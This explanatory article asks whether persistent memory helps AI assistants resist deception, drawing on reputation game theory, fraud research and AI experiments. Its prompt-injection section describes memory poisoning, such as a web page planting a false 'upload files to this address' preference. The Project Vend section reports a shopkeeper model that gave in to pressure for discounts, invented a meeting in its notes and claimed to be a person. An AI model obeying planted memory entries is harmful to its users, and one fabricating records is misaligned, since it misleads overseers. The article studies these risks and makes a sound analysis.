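# Does persistent memory make AI assistants harder to con, or easier?

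## What does an assistant remember between conversations?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a company's product built around a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use assistants to answer questions, write and plan, and increasingly to take actions such as reading mail, filling in forms and buying things. These abilities make assistants worth deceiving. A user may lie to an assistant to get help it would otherwise refuse, and a fraudster may put a lie in an email so that the assistant works against its own user. At first, ChatGPT carried nothing from one conversation to the next, so it had no record of earlier lies. Since 2024, it and its main rivals have gained persistent memory, which is information that an assistant stores in one session and can read in later ones. A session is one conversation or task, after which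 the software clears the model's working text. Memory helps people avoid being cheated twice, but whether it also helps an assistant depends on what the assistant remembers and who can add to its memory.

### The model and its notes

A language model by itself retains nothing between sessions. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary conversation doesn't change them. Within a session, the model appears to remember because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. The next session starts with the same weights but without those messages. In products that have memory, the software stores text outside the model and adds it to the model's input later.

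*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks* (DeChant, 2025) gives three reasons to doubt that keeping every past conversation and showing the model all of it will work: reprocessing a whole history at every step is very inefficient, an agent that runs for decades will outgrow any model's capacity, and models perform worse on very long texts. So the assistant needs some way to choose what to save and what to show the model.

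Suppose that in March a user asks for weeknight recipes and mentions being vegetarian. In the first step, the memory write, the assistant or other software that follows the conversation saves a line such as "The user is vegetarian." The line is stored under the user's account. In June, the user opens a new session and asks for a dinner menu for six. In the retrieval step, the software selects the saved line and gives it to the model with the request. In the final step, use, the model reads both and proposes a mushroom risotto instead of a roast chicken.

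Any of these steps can fail while the others work. If the user was only cooking for a vegetarian guest, the assistant may wrongly save that the user is vegetarian. It may fail to retrieve a true memory when it matters, or retrieve it and suggest chicken anyway. A memory's effect can also be hard to spot from outside, since ChatGPT may use a remembered diet to word a web search for restaurants, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

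The saved line is also a limited kind of memory. Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, which is memory of events one took part in, from semantic memory, which is memory of facts. DeChant's examples are remembering a trip to Paris and remembering that Paris is the capital of France. "The user is vegetarian" is a semantic memory, saved without the conversation that produced it. When ChatGPT's memory first appeared, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) stated that memories were not linked to specific conversations. Losing the conversation hardly matters for remembering a diet, but it matters a good deal for recognising a cheat, because it helps to know who said what, when, and how it turned out.

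### The cycle in two formulas

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a study of attacks on assistants' memory, put the cycle into two formulas. The first covers the session in which something gets saved:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

M is the memory bank, which holds everything stored about the user so far. U = (q, d) is the user's input, where q is the request and d is any material the user attaches or links to, such as a document or a web page. W, the memory writer, takes U and M and returns any new entries. The symbol ∪ means union, so the updated bank, M′, contains both the old entries and the new ones. In the March conversation, M and d are empty, q is the request for recipes that mentions being vegetarian, and W returns one line.

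The second formula covers a later session:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

U′ is the new input, here the request for a dinner menu. R is the retrieval mechanism, which uses the new input to select some memories from the updated bank M′. G is the language model, which generates the response y, here the menu, from the new input and those memories.

Two features of this system matter for deception. First, the writer W receives all of U, including d, so text that the user never wrote can become a memory about the user. Second, G receives only what R passes to it. The model that plans the June dinner has a sentence about the user but not the page or conversation it came from, unless the system also keeps and retrieves that source.

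The formulas simplify by using a union, which only adds memories, whereas real systems also revise and delete them. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of its newest memory system, ChatGPT can update a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to record that they went, once the trip is over.

### Who writes, and what the model sees

Designs differ first in what serves as W. In one design, which ChatGPT used at first, the model saves memories itself with a tool, a function it can call by writing a command. The developer Simon Willison's blog post *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* reproduces the instructions that the model received at the start of every conversation. They told it to address a message to a tool named "bio" and write down whatever it chose to save.

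In the other design, a separate program called the memory manager reads the conversation and selects what to save. Pulipaka and colleagues use Mem0, a widely cited manager, as their example. The main model may answer a question about a web page sensibly while the manager saves something false from the same page. Managers such as Mem0 also run only after the system has taken in the hostile text, so, as Pulipaka and colleagues point out, there is no chance to intervene during the conversation.

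The second difference is in retrieval, R. The simplest method is to show the model everything. Early ChatGPT did this by including its saved notes in the model's instructions in each later conversation. This works for a short list, but it also means that one bad entry is present in every session, whatever the topic.

Many assistants instead retrieve memories by similarity. The software turns each memory and the new request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with related meanings near each other. It usually compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. "What should I cook on Saturday?" would probably land close to "The user is vegetarian" and far from "The user drives a diesel van." A request to book somewhere nice for a sister's birthday might land too far from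 the diet note for the software to retrieve it, although the diet matters there too. Because the wording of a memory affects how often the software retrieves it, an attacker has a reason to choose the words carefully.

A third approach leaves the choice to a language model, which can connect a birthday dinner with food. OpenAI says ChatGPT currently works in roughly this way, looking for relevant context when that is likely to improve the answer rather than searching the user's history for every reply.

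### From a list of notes to a running profile

OpenAI began testing memory with a small portion of ChatGPT's users on February 13, 2024, and dates the launch to April of that year. According to its updates, the feature reached free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users on September 5, 2024, along with a notice that told users when ChatGPT had saved something. These "saved memories" depended on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. OpenAI now compares the experience to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest.

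The larger change came on April 10, 2025, when ChatGPT started to draw on all of a user's past conversations, at first only for paying subscribers. Free users got a lighter version that June. A background process that OpenAI calls dreaming goes through the chat history and automatically selects what to keep. In mid-2026 the company introduced a much more capable version. The new system continually updates a broad summary of the user instead of keeping separate items like the old list, though some users can still switch back to the list.

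ChatGPT's memory also draws on more material than it used to. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the default model began to use past chats, uploaded files and, for users who had connected it, Gmail. A companion feature shows users some of the context behind an answer, but OpenAI warns that the listed sources may not include every factor that shaped a reply, and that the summary page can leave out things ChatGPT remembers. In late 2026 users can correct the summary but cannot be sure it shows everything, whereas in 2024 they could read the whole list of notes and delete a false one.

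Google's Gemini gained memory in 2024, and Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot gained it in 2025. Pulipaka and colleagues class Claude and Gemini with ChatGPT as assistants in which the model controls what is written to memory. That now describes only part of ChatGPT's system, because dreaming also writes to memory in the background.

Personal agents take this further, because they act through the user's own accounts and keep working between conversations. OpenAI launched agents called dots on September 29, 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and works through apps the user connects, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, and a user who texts a dot reaches the same memory as in the ChatGPT app. On December 2 the company extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. An example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* shows how much they rely on memory: a dot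 notices that a television the user bought weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

Users have less control over a dot's memory than over ChatGPT's. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*, citing OpenAI's privacy documentation, reports that disconnecting an app does not erase what the dot has already saved from it, and that users cannot delete a dot's memories one by one. In January 2025, DeChant proposed that users should be able to add and delete an agent's memories and that agents should not be able to edit them. Dots do not fully meet the first proposal, and hardly any memory system that writes and revises its own entries could meet the second.

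Meta launched its agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026. In *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), Meta says users can view and edit what Muse remembers, tell it to forget a topic or a person, or wipe its memory and start again. Meta also promises that Muse will ask before it sends an email or buys anything, and that a separate security agent checks its actions against the user's permissions. Muse updates a profile of the user every hour from chats, messages and emails, and analyses the day's conversations each night, according to Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise*, which summarises a TIME investigation that Meta did not dispute.

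Muse also keeps notes on other people. The security researcher Karan Joshi extracted its internal instructions, which describe an hourly process that can create a page for each person in the user's life, with sections for facts, history and the relationship. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it* relays these findings from WIRED, along with Meta's defence of the practice. A page might record, for example, that the sender of an invoice is the plumber who once worked on the user's bathroom. ChatGPT's early memory was mostly about the user's own tastes and projects, whereas a page on the plumber is much closer to the kind of memory people use to decide whom to trust.

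### Prompt injection

A language model receives the company's rules, the user's request and the contents of any web page it reads as one stream of text, and it has to work out which parts to obey. Prompt injection exploits this by using text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction to override what the company or the user wanted. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the assistant supplies the text, for instance by telling it to ignore the company's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the text is hidden in content that the assistant reads, such as a web page or an email, and the assistant follows it as if it came from the user.

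An indirect injection usually does its damage within the session if the assistant has no memory, but if it has one, the hidden text can include an instruction to save a memory, which can then affect later sessions. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a marketing page that gets an assistant to remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, so that later shopping advice favours it. A more harmful version stores the claim that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address, which belongs to the attacker. Researchers call this memory poisoning and have carried it out on commercial assistants as well as in simulations.

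### Whose records, and whose lie

An assistant's memory is separate from the provider's account record. The model reads the memory while it composes an answer, and the user can usually edit it or switch it off. The account record is what the company keeps about a user's past conduct and can use for safety decisions, and the user's memory settings do not control it. OpenAI says that turning Memory off does not disable "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations", and that it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

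Suppose a user tricks ChatGPT into drafting a fake letter from a bank, then deletes the chat and every memory of it. The assistant starts the next session without any memory of the letter, but the company may still hold a trace. Each ChatGPT account also has its own memory, so if the user switches to a second account, the assistant won't remember what happened in the first. However, OpenAI's description of its security history feature says the company logs the time, location and device details of sign-ins, which could in principle link the two accounts. A company can therefore catch a repeat offender through its records even if the assistant remembers nothing about that person.

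It also matters who is lying and who is harmed. Sometimes the user deceives the assistant, for example by claiming to be a nurse in order to learn a lethal dose. Such a lie can get around the company's rules, or harm third parties or the user. Memory might help here, because an assistant that remembers a user claiming to be a nurse on Monday can question the same user's claim to be a locksmith on Tuesday. But the user controls the memory, and can delete Monday's claim or spend a month building up a false history before asking for anything.

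At other times an outsider deceives the assistant and the user is harmed. In the notation above, a dishonest user controls q and can also choose d, while the outsider controls at most some of d. The attacker whom Pulipaka and colleagues model cannot see the memory bank or write to it directly, and is absent from the later session in which the false entry takes effect. The user wants the memory to be accurate and has every reason to help correct the false entry if anyone discovers it.

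A fraudster can also con the agent without injecting any instructions, by emailing an invoice in the plumber's name. The agent could catch the fraud if its page on the plumber holds the real bank details, but if an earlier email has put the fraudster's details there, the invoice will pass the same check.

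## Why do history and reputation make people harder to con?

A bookkeeper may catch the false plumber's invoice because the email reads oddly, or because he or she remembers that the real plumber always phones first. The firm may also require a call to the supplier before anyone changes its bank details. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan sort such defences into three layers in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Instinct gives people a sense of what is normal and makes them careful about large or irreversible losses. Social learning tells them whom to trust, because they remember who helped them and who reneged, and gratitude and anger lead them to respond in kind. Institutions add training, approvals and a boss to ask, which let people deal with strangers all day.

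Schneier and Raghavan's main example is a drive-through worker, who would refuse if a customer ordered a burger and then demanded the contents of the cash drawer. They argue that language models fall for such requests because models lack people's layers of defence. Models do not learn defences from repeated dealings with people, and they judge who is asking, and in what role, by similarity between texts. Training also makes them eager to please and quick to answer when a worker would stop and ask the manager.

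Persistent memory could plausibly supply some of the social learning. Schneier and Raghavan don't discuss this, although ChatGPT had been drawing on past conversations for nine months when their essay appeared on Schneier's blog in January 2026. They mention that Simon Willison prefers to wipe a model's context once it has gone wrong, so they don't assume that more history always helps. Whether memory could protect an assistant depends on why it protects people, which game theory explains most clearly.

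### What a cheat stands to lose

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) based *The Evolution of Cooperation* on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores more points whatever the other player does, so two selfish players who meet once will both defect and get 1 point each instead of 3.

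Things change if they may meet again, because each can answer today's move tomorrow. Later rounds count for less, partly because people prefer to be paid sooner and partly because the relationship may end. Axelrod therefore multiplies the value of each successive round by a number w between 0 and 1. One point in every round is then worth

1 + w + w² + w³ + … = 1/(1 − w)

which comes to 10 when w is 0.9. Suppose the other player uses Tit for Tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever its opponent did last. Steady cooperation with such a player is worth 3 × 10 = 30. Constant defection earns 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, which is worth 5 + 9 = 14. When Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament, Tit for Tat was the simplest of the fourteen entries and won. It won again in a second round with sixty-two.

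The same sum shows when a con pays. Suppose a plumber earns 10 from each honest job for a regular customer, and w is again 0.9. The relationship is worth

10/(1 − 0.9) = 100

In any round, the plumber could instead pull off a con worth 60. If the customer then never calls again, the plumber loses the 100 that honesty would have brought in, so a calculating plumber stays honest. The customer only has to remember what happened and go elsewhere, which doesn't require being a good judge of character. But the plumber has to care about the future. If w drops to 0.8, the relationship is worth only 50 and the con pays, and a plumber who is about to leave town has almost no future business to lose.

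### Reputation among strangers

Axelrod's basic game leaves out reputation, meaning information about someone's past conduct that others use to decide whether to trust them. Each player knows only how the other has treated them personally. That knowledge is little help against strangers, who commit many frauds.

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models a population in which the same two individuals hardly ever meet twice. In each round, a randomly chosen donor can give up some payoff to raise a randomly chosen recipient's payoff by a larger amount. Helping raises the donor's public score by one point, and refusing lowers it by one. Each player helps anyone whose score is at or above a certain threshold, and players who do well leave more offspring with the same threshold. In one simulation with 100 players, helping reduced the donor's payoff by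 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1, and each player took part in only 2.5 interactions per generation on average. After 166 generations, every player had a threshold of zero.

Players don't need to know everyone's score for this to work. In a simplified version of the model, Nowak and Sigmund show that cooperation can be stable only if

q > c/b

where q is the probability of knowing the other player's score. With the numbers above, knowing slightly more than one score in ten could be enough. Word has to travel, though. When about ten onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative rules made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, but 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

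In the model, once nearly everyone cooperates, players who help without checking scores do as well as those who check, so the players who don't check can become more common by chance. Defectors then return because they have plenty of victims. People who never check reputations therefore make cheating more profitable, including for cheats who target other people.

### When a new name is cheap

All of this assumes that a cheat cannot shed a bad score. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999; journal version 2001), Friedman and Resnick asked what happens online, where changing identity may take a few keystrokes. A cheap pseudonym is a new identity, perhaps a second ChatGPT account, that is so easy to create that its owner can use it to leave a bad reputation behind.

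Suppose the plumber finds customers through a website, runs the con worth 60, and comes back in the next round under a new name that customers trust at once. From then on the plumber deals honestly. The con brings in 60 now, and the new relationship is worth 100 from the next round, or 90 at today's value:

60 + 0.9 × 100 = 150

The con is worth 150, which beats the 100 from staying honest. If the website charges a fee F for the new name, payable immediately, the con is worth 150 − F, so honesty earns more only when F is above 50. The threshold is 50 because the con earns 60 in a round that would otherwise have earned 10, and later rounds earn the same either way. Without a fee, a plumber who cheats under a new name every round makes 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600.

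Customers can impose a similar cost without a fee by distrusting newcomers. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. They describe eBay sellers who waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear but shipped to established buyers straight away, and traders of game cards who made the person without a reputation send first. In the plumber's case, a new name would have to earn nothing for its first eight rounds to make the con unprofitable. An honest newcomer would also earn nothing in those rounds, losing about 57 of the 100 that the relationship is worth.

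Friedman and Resnick prove that a large community cannot do much better than imposing dues on newcomers when names are free and people occasionally make mistakes. One alternative they consider is to trust newcomers until somebody cheats, after which everyone distrusts them. In a large group, somebody has nearly always cheated or hit the wrong key, so newcomers would nearly always be distrusted. The dues in their game are small because a cheater gains little from each betrayal. If a tenth of the members leave and are replaced every round, the best stable outcome is about 5% below full cooperation.

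Entry fees have a different drawback, which is that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out poor but honest people. Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers". A trusted intermediary gives each person one identifier for a particular community, and encryption prevents the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom. People can stay anonymous but cannot start again with a clean record, unless they borrow someone else's true identity to get another identifier. In the model this restores nearly full cooperation, because members distrust anyone without an identifier.

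Distrust causes social harm that the model leaves out. Friedman and Resnick quote a report about someone who called herself Kim, said she was 15, and deceived an online support group for parents of premature babies for months. The group had about 400 members. After they learned the truth, many stopped posting, and the rest agreed to give a coordinator information proving that they were parents. Some newcomers found the suspicion off-putting.

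### Four conditions

The plumber's calculation can go wrong in four places, which gives four conditions for memory to protect anyone.

- The cheat needs a stable identity. Otherwise the bad record belongs to a name that nobody uses any more.
- The record must be accurate. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder urged users to leave negative feedback when a trade deserved it, apparently because many held back for fear of getting some in return.
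- The victim, or someone else who keeps the record, must recognise the betrayal. Axelrod's example is a ban on nuclear tests, which was hard to agree while monitors struggled to tell explosions from earthquakes.
- There must be a consequence. Someone has to read the record and refuse the next deal, or at least offer worse terms.

A weakness in any of these four conditions makes the con more attractive. Suppose the plumber loses the customer with probability p after a con, and otherwise keeps them. The con is then worth 60 + (1 − p) × 90, which is less than 100 only if p is above 5/9, or about 56%. If each condition holds 85% of the time, independently of the others, all four hold only 52% of the time, so the con pays.

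Memory can help even when it doesn't deter the con. A customer who remembers being conned by a plumber can avoid being conned again, even if the plumber never thought about the future. This matters for assistants because whoever wrote a poisoned web page may have no ongoing relationship with the user to lose. An assistant that remembered the page as hostile could ignore it next time, but only if it had noticed the attack and could recognise the same author at a new address.

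### How well do people remember cheats?

If remembering cheats matters so much, people might be unusually good at it. In *Enhanced memory for faces of cheaters*, Mealey, Daood and Krage (1996) asked students to rate the attractiveness of men in photographs, each shown with an invented sentence about the man. A week later, the students were better at recognising the men described as cheats than the others. Mehl and Buchner challenged that result with three experiments in *No enhanced memory for faces of cheaters*.

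Recognising someone is different from remembering what they did. Psychologists call the second ability source memory, meaning memory for the context in which one met a person or learned a fact. Bell and Buchner (2009), in *Enhanced Source Memory for Names of Cheaters*, found that people were no better at recognising cheats' names, but were better at remembering that those names went with cheating. The review *How Adaptive Is Memory for Cheaters?* warns against taking this as proof of a special mental faculty for catching cheats, since more general habits of memory may explain it.

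One such habit is remembering surprising behaviour well. *Memory and metamemory for social interactions* (Mieth, Schaper and colleagues, 2020) reports that people remember cheating particularly well when the cheat had a trustworthy face. That is useful, because a successful con artist presumably looks honest. But people don't know that their memory works this way. Participants played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for real money and predicted, after each round, how well they would remember what their partner had done. On average, they expected to remember behaviour better when it matched the partner's face, which is the opposite of how their memory works.

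When source memory fails, people guess, and they guess from appearances. In *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation* (2016), participants were more likely to guess that a partner had cheated if the partner looked untrustworthy. Mieth and colleagues use a model that separates such guesses from real memories. Suppose someone recognises a face. With probability d they also remember what its owner did, and otherwise they guess "cheat" with probability g. They will correctly label a cheat with probability

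d + (1 − d)g

and wrongly label an honest person with probability (1 − d)g. To take some made-up numbers, let d be 0.4 and let g be 0.7 for a shifty-looking face. The cheat gets the right label 82% of the time, which looks like an excellent memory until one notices that an equally shifty-looking honest person gets the same label 42% of the time.

Even a real memory may lack detail. Bell, Buchner and colleagues (2012), in *How Specific Is Source Memory for Faces of Cheaters?*, found that better memory for emotional information about a person does not always come with better memory for the details. Someone may remember that a builder was bad news but not whether the builder overcharged them, missed an appointment or only came up in a friend's angry story. A vague memory is often enough reason to avoid a person, but it is poor evidence if the person disputes it.

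People also have to act on what they remember. Abel (2025), in *Does collaborative remembering serve a directive function?*, ran three experiments in which groups of three met over video. Each participant first saw the faces of 24 supposed players. Half of the players cooperated, which earned the participant 10 cents, and the other half cheated, which cost the participant 10 cents. When participants later chose whether to cooperate with each player, they favoured those who had cooperated before, but in the first two experiments they treated former cheats much like strangers.

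The theory of cheap pseudonyms suggests that this can still discourage cheating, even though it looks like a failure to punish. If people are as wary of strangers as they are of known cheats, a cheat gains nothing by changing names. Players stay honest because a good record earns them better treatment.

Abel's results are less encouraging about gossip. Some groups took a memory test together between the two games, so that members could tell each other about players whom only one of them had met. In the second experiment, these groups correctly identified 71% of the cooperators and cheats, compared with 47% for people working alone. But when members then made their own choices, they did no better than people who hadn't discussed the players. Discussion still didn't help in the third experiment, when Abel told some groups that their members had seen different faces and could learn from each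 other. The participants met only briefly, as faces on a screen, and played for pennies, so people may listen harder when a friend warns them about a real builder. Still, unlike Nowak and Sigmund's players, who use every score they know, Abel's participants didn't act on all the information they had.

### Repeat victims of fraud

Records from real frauds show that some victims respond to scams many times. *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema and Langton, 2021) studied databases that US postal inspectors seized from mail fraudsters, covering two decades and more than 2 million victims. The 10,000 people who responded most often did so between 82 and 562 times each. On average, they were 78 years old and lost $4,700.

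Age explains only some of this. *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud* (DeLiema, Langton and colleagues, 2023) used records of nearly one million victims of four mail fraud businesses to estimate the risk of falling for another scam. Victims in their 70s and 80s had a 9% higher risk than those in their 50s, and victims in their 20s had a 24% lower risk. *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used a survey of 934 known victims, with an average age of almost 75, and linked more incidents to loneliness, willingness to take financial risks, and behaviour such as answering calls from unknown numbers.

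These figures cover only victims, so they do not show how many people threw the next letter away after one bad experience. They do show that a long history with fraudsters is no protection by itself, probably because many victims never realised they had been cheated. Someone who sends money to claim a lottery prize and hears nothing may conclude that they were unlucky. Memory helped the fraudsters in these cases, because they kept good records of each victim's name, address, age and number of payments.

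If victims are defrauded partly because they don't recognise the fraud, telling them about it should help. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of this idea with older people who had already paid mail fraudsters. One group received a letter from the Postal Inspection Service telling them that they had paid money to a scam, that others might target them, and how to spot such mail. A second group received the same letter and five more mailings, two weeks apart. A control group received nothing. The researchers checked the return addresses on mail that inspectors had intercepted on its way to fraudsters, so they didn't have to rely on victims to report their own mistakes.

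Over four months, the single letter reduced repeat victimisation by 8.6% and the series of letters reduced it by 22.4%. Because the letters also gave general advice, the trial does not show how much of the effect came from learning about the past fraud. Most of the repeat victimisation continued after an official source had corrected the record, so people need a good deal more than a correct record to change what they do.

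### Long cons

Mail fraudsters can profit from victims who fail to learn from the past, while a long con misleads victims who do learn by staging experiences that teach them the wrong lesson. Schneier and Raghavan describe the "big store" cons of the Depression, in which teams of swindlers set up entire fake businesses to draw people in. Their modern example is pig-butchering, in which an online scammer builds a victim's trust through a long series of friendly exchanges before taking the money.

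The plumber earns 10 from every honest job, so building a good reputation is profitable. The customer remembers each job accurately and gradually trusts the plumber with more, until one day they hand over 300 in advance for a new bathroom. The relationship is still worth only 100 to the plumber, who does better to take the 300 and disappear, even if the customer never forgets it. The customer had no earlier betrayal to remember, and they paid in advance because they accurately remembered the honest jobs.

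Starting small is usually a sensible way to deal with strangers. Friedman and Resnick cite an economic model in which partners begin with low stakes and raise them as trust grows, which gives each a reason to protect a relationship that took time to build. A long con follows the same steps, and the victim may be unable to tell the two apart until the last one. A good history is therefore safest as a reason to keep doing business at about the same scale. When a familiar partner asks for much more than before, even if their record is spotless, the customer has to compare the sum at stake with what the partner would lose by vanishing.

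## Does remembering past dealings make an assistant harder to con?

A con artist who fails with a regular customer may well lose that customer. One who fails with an assistant that has no memory can open a new session and try again. Suppose that a certain kind of lie works on the assistant 2% of the time, and that each attempt is independent of the others. Someone who makes n attempts then succeeds at least once with probability

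1 − 0.98ⁿ

With 100 attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 87%. If the assistant or its provider refuses to deal with the user after three failures, the probability falls to 6%. But a user who opens 34 accounts and makes three attempts from each gets 102 attempts, which raises the probability back to 87%.

The 2% is only an illustration, and the result depends on other assumptions too. Attempts aren't independent if the same lie always gets the same answer, in which case the user needs a hundred different lies. But users remember their attempts even when the assistant doesn't, and can improve on whatever came closest, so the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. The limit of three also works only if someone notices each failure. An assistant that asks a fake nurse for more details and gets no reply may never record that anyone tried to deceive it. If it notices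 only one failure in three, a persistent user has a 16% chance of succeeding before it notices a third. Using 34 accounts restores the user's odds only if the accounts cost nothing and the provider doesn't connect them.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, measured how often scams succeed by having language models play both scammer and victim. In 18,648 conversations of up to ten turns, the scams worked 4.1% to 5.4% of the time, depending on whether the models spoke Chinese or English. At 4.1%, a hundred independent attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success. The victims explicitly identified the scam in only about a third of the conversations, and many of the rest ran out of turns or broke down, so a victim with memory would often have had no clear verdict to remember. The victim models played ordinary people and remembered nothing between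 conversations, so the study gives a baseline but doesn't show what memory would change.

The retry calculation also treats memory as a counter with a penalty attached. A real assistant's memory is more like a notebook. The model has to write down the failure, find the note later and act on it.

### A shopkeeper with a notebook

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had a model with a notebook run a small shop for employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the experiment, called Project Vend, the shopkeeper was Claude Sonnet 3.7 with instructions and tools, nicknamed Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout.

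The shop's full history would have been too long for the model to read, so Claudius had tools for keeping notes on information such as the shop's balance and expected cash flow. It didn't have customer relationship management software, which businesses use to keep a file on each customer. Nothing in the setup prompted Claudius to record which employees had already talked it into something.

The employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it gave in easily about money. People cajoled it over Slack into issuing discount codes, and others used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Much of this was haggling rather than deception, but a shopkeeper who learned from experience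 would have resisted both.

Claudius didn't reliably learn. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed this was an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would get rid of discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests, and also named learning and memory as substantial challenges. Anthropic doesn't report whether Claudius failed to write the new policy down, failed to look it up, or read it and gave in anyway. Each failure would need a different remedy, and better memory would do little if Claudius had read the policy and given in.

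The notes could also be wrong. Over two days around the start of April, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, then claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders in a blue blazer. Its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, though nobody had planted the false entry. Claudius cited the meeting to explain its behaviour to puzzled staff.

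Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the shop did much better and weekly losses largely disappeared. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It had CRM software, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before placing an order. New instructions made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also had a boss, an AI agent named Seymour Cash, who set targets and ruled on requests for leniency.

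After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. These figures make Cash look stricter than it was, since it approved lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up the whole price, while a discount gave up only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash, its chief executive. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so asking Cash for approval added little independent judgment.

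None of this shows what effect the customer files had, because other things changed in the second phase. The assistant had a more capable model, better instructions, a visible cost price, a research procedure and a boss, as well as any record of an employee's earlier requests for discounts. Employees were also getting tired of pressing for deals. To measure the effect of memory, Anthropic would have had to run the same model with the same tools, once with the customer files and once without.

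Anthropic gives more credit to the procedures, which it compares to institutional memory. A rule such as "check the cost before you quote a price" preserves the lesson of a past mistake without recording who exploited it. The rule therefore protects the shop from strangers and from old customers using new names, whereas a customer file protects it only from people it can recognise.

Claudius remained easy to fool with a plain lie. During a vote on what to call the new boss, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole section of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague named Mihir. Claudius believed it. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to take back control. A perfect memory of everyone involved would have helped only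 if the liar had a record of lying, so Claudius needed to ask to see the votes.

The shop probably met the first of the four conditions for memory to protect anyone, a stable identity, because customers wrote from their work accounts. It met the other three only weakly, since the notes were unreliable, Claudius often didn't recognise that it was being conned, and Anthropic doesn't report that anyone got worse terms because of an earlier trick.

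### Reputation in a game of hidden traitors

Simulations can hold the model fixed and change only its memory. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had agents running GPT-5.1 play 188 games of The Resistance: Avalon. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are evil, and their roles are secret. A leader proposes a team for each mission, everyone votes on it, and an evil player on the team can sabotage the mission. The evil side wins if three missions fail, or if three succeed but it then identifies Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil.

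After each game, the software revealed all the roles and every agent wrote observations about the others. In the games with memory, agents took these notes into the next game, where the players kept their names but drew new roles at random. The design therefore ensured that identities were stable, that agents had an accurate account of who had been evil, and that they would recognize every betrayal. Whether betrayal had consequences, the remaining condition, depended on the agents.

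The agents did act on reputation. The same five players played 50 consecutive games, and Ellawela counted the approving words in the agents' notes to identify the two best-regarded and two worst-regarded players after game 20. In the remaining games, the best-regarded pair got 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 that the worst-regarded pair got. The difference was still 38% when Ellawela excluded cases in which leaders picked themselves.

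That preference may have been useless. Roles were random, so a good reputation from earlier games was no evidence about who was evil in the current one, and a well-regarded player who drew an evil role would have found it easier to join a team. The reputations may also have been largely luck, since all five players ran on the same model. Agents called the player Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which Bob was good and never after games in which Bob was evil, so a player who drew good roles early would have collected more praise. By game 35, Bob was warning the others that relying on past games could be a trap.

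In a more direct test, reported in an appendix, Ellawela ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, ten of each for every group size from five to ten players. The table comparing them has no label showing which side's wins it counts, but its figures for the games with memory match the evil side's win rates elsewhere in the paper. If the table counts the evil side's wins, that side won 48 of the 60 games without memory (80%) and 40 of the 60 with it (67%).

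This is weak evidence that memory reduced successful deception. A gap of that size would turn up by chance about one time in ten if memory made no difference, and the games with memory weren't independent of each other. The effect also varied a lot. With nine players, the evil side's wins fell from nine to five, but with eight players they rose from nine to ten. Agents with memory also kept notes on their own play, so the good side may have improved through practice rather than by learning about particular opponents.

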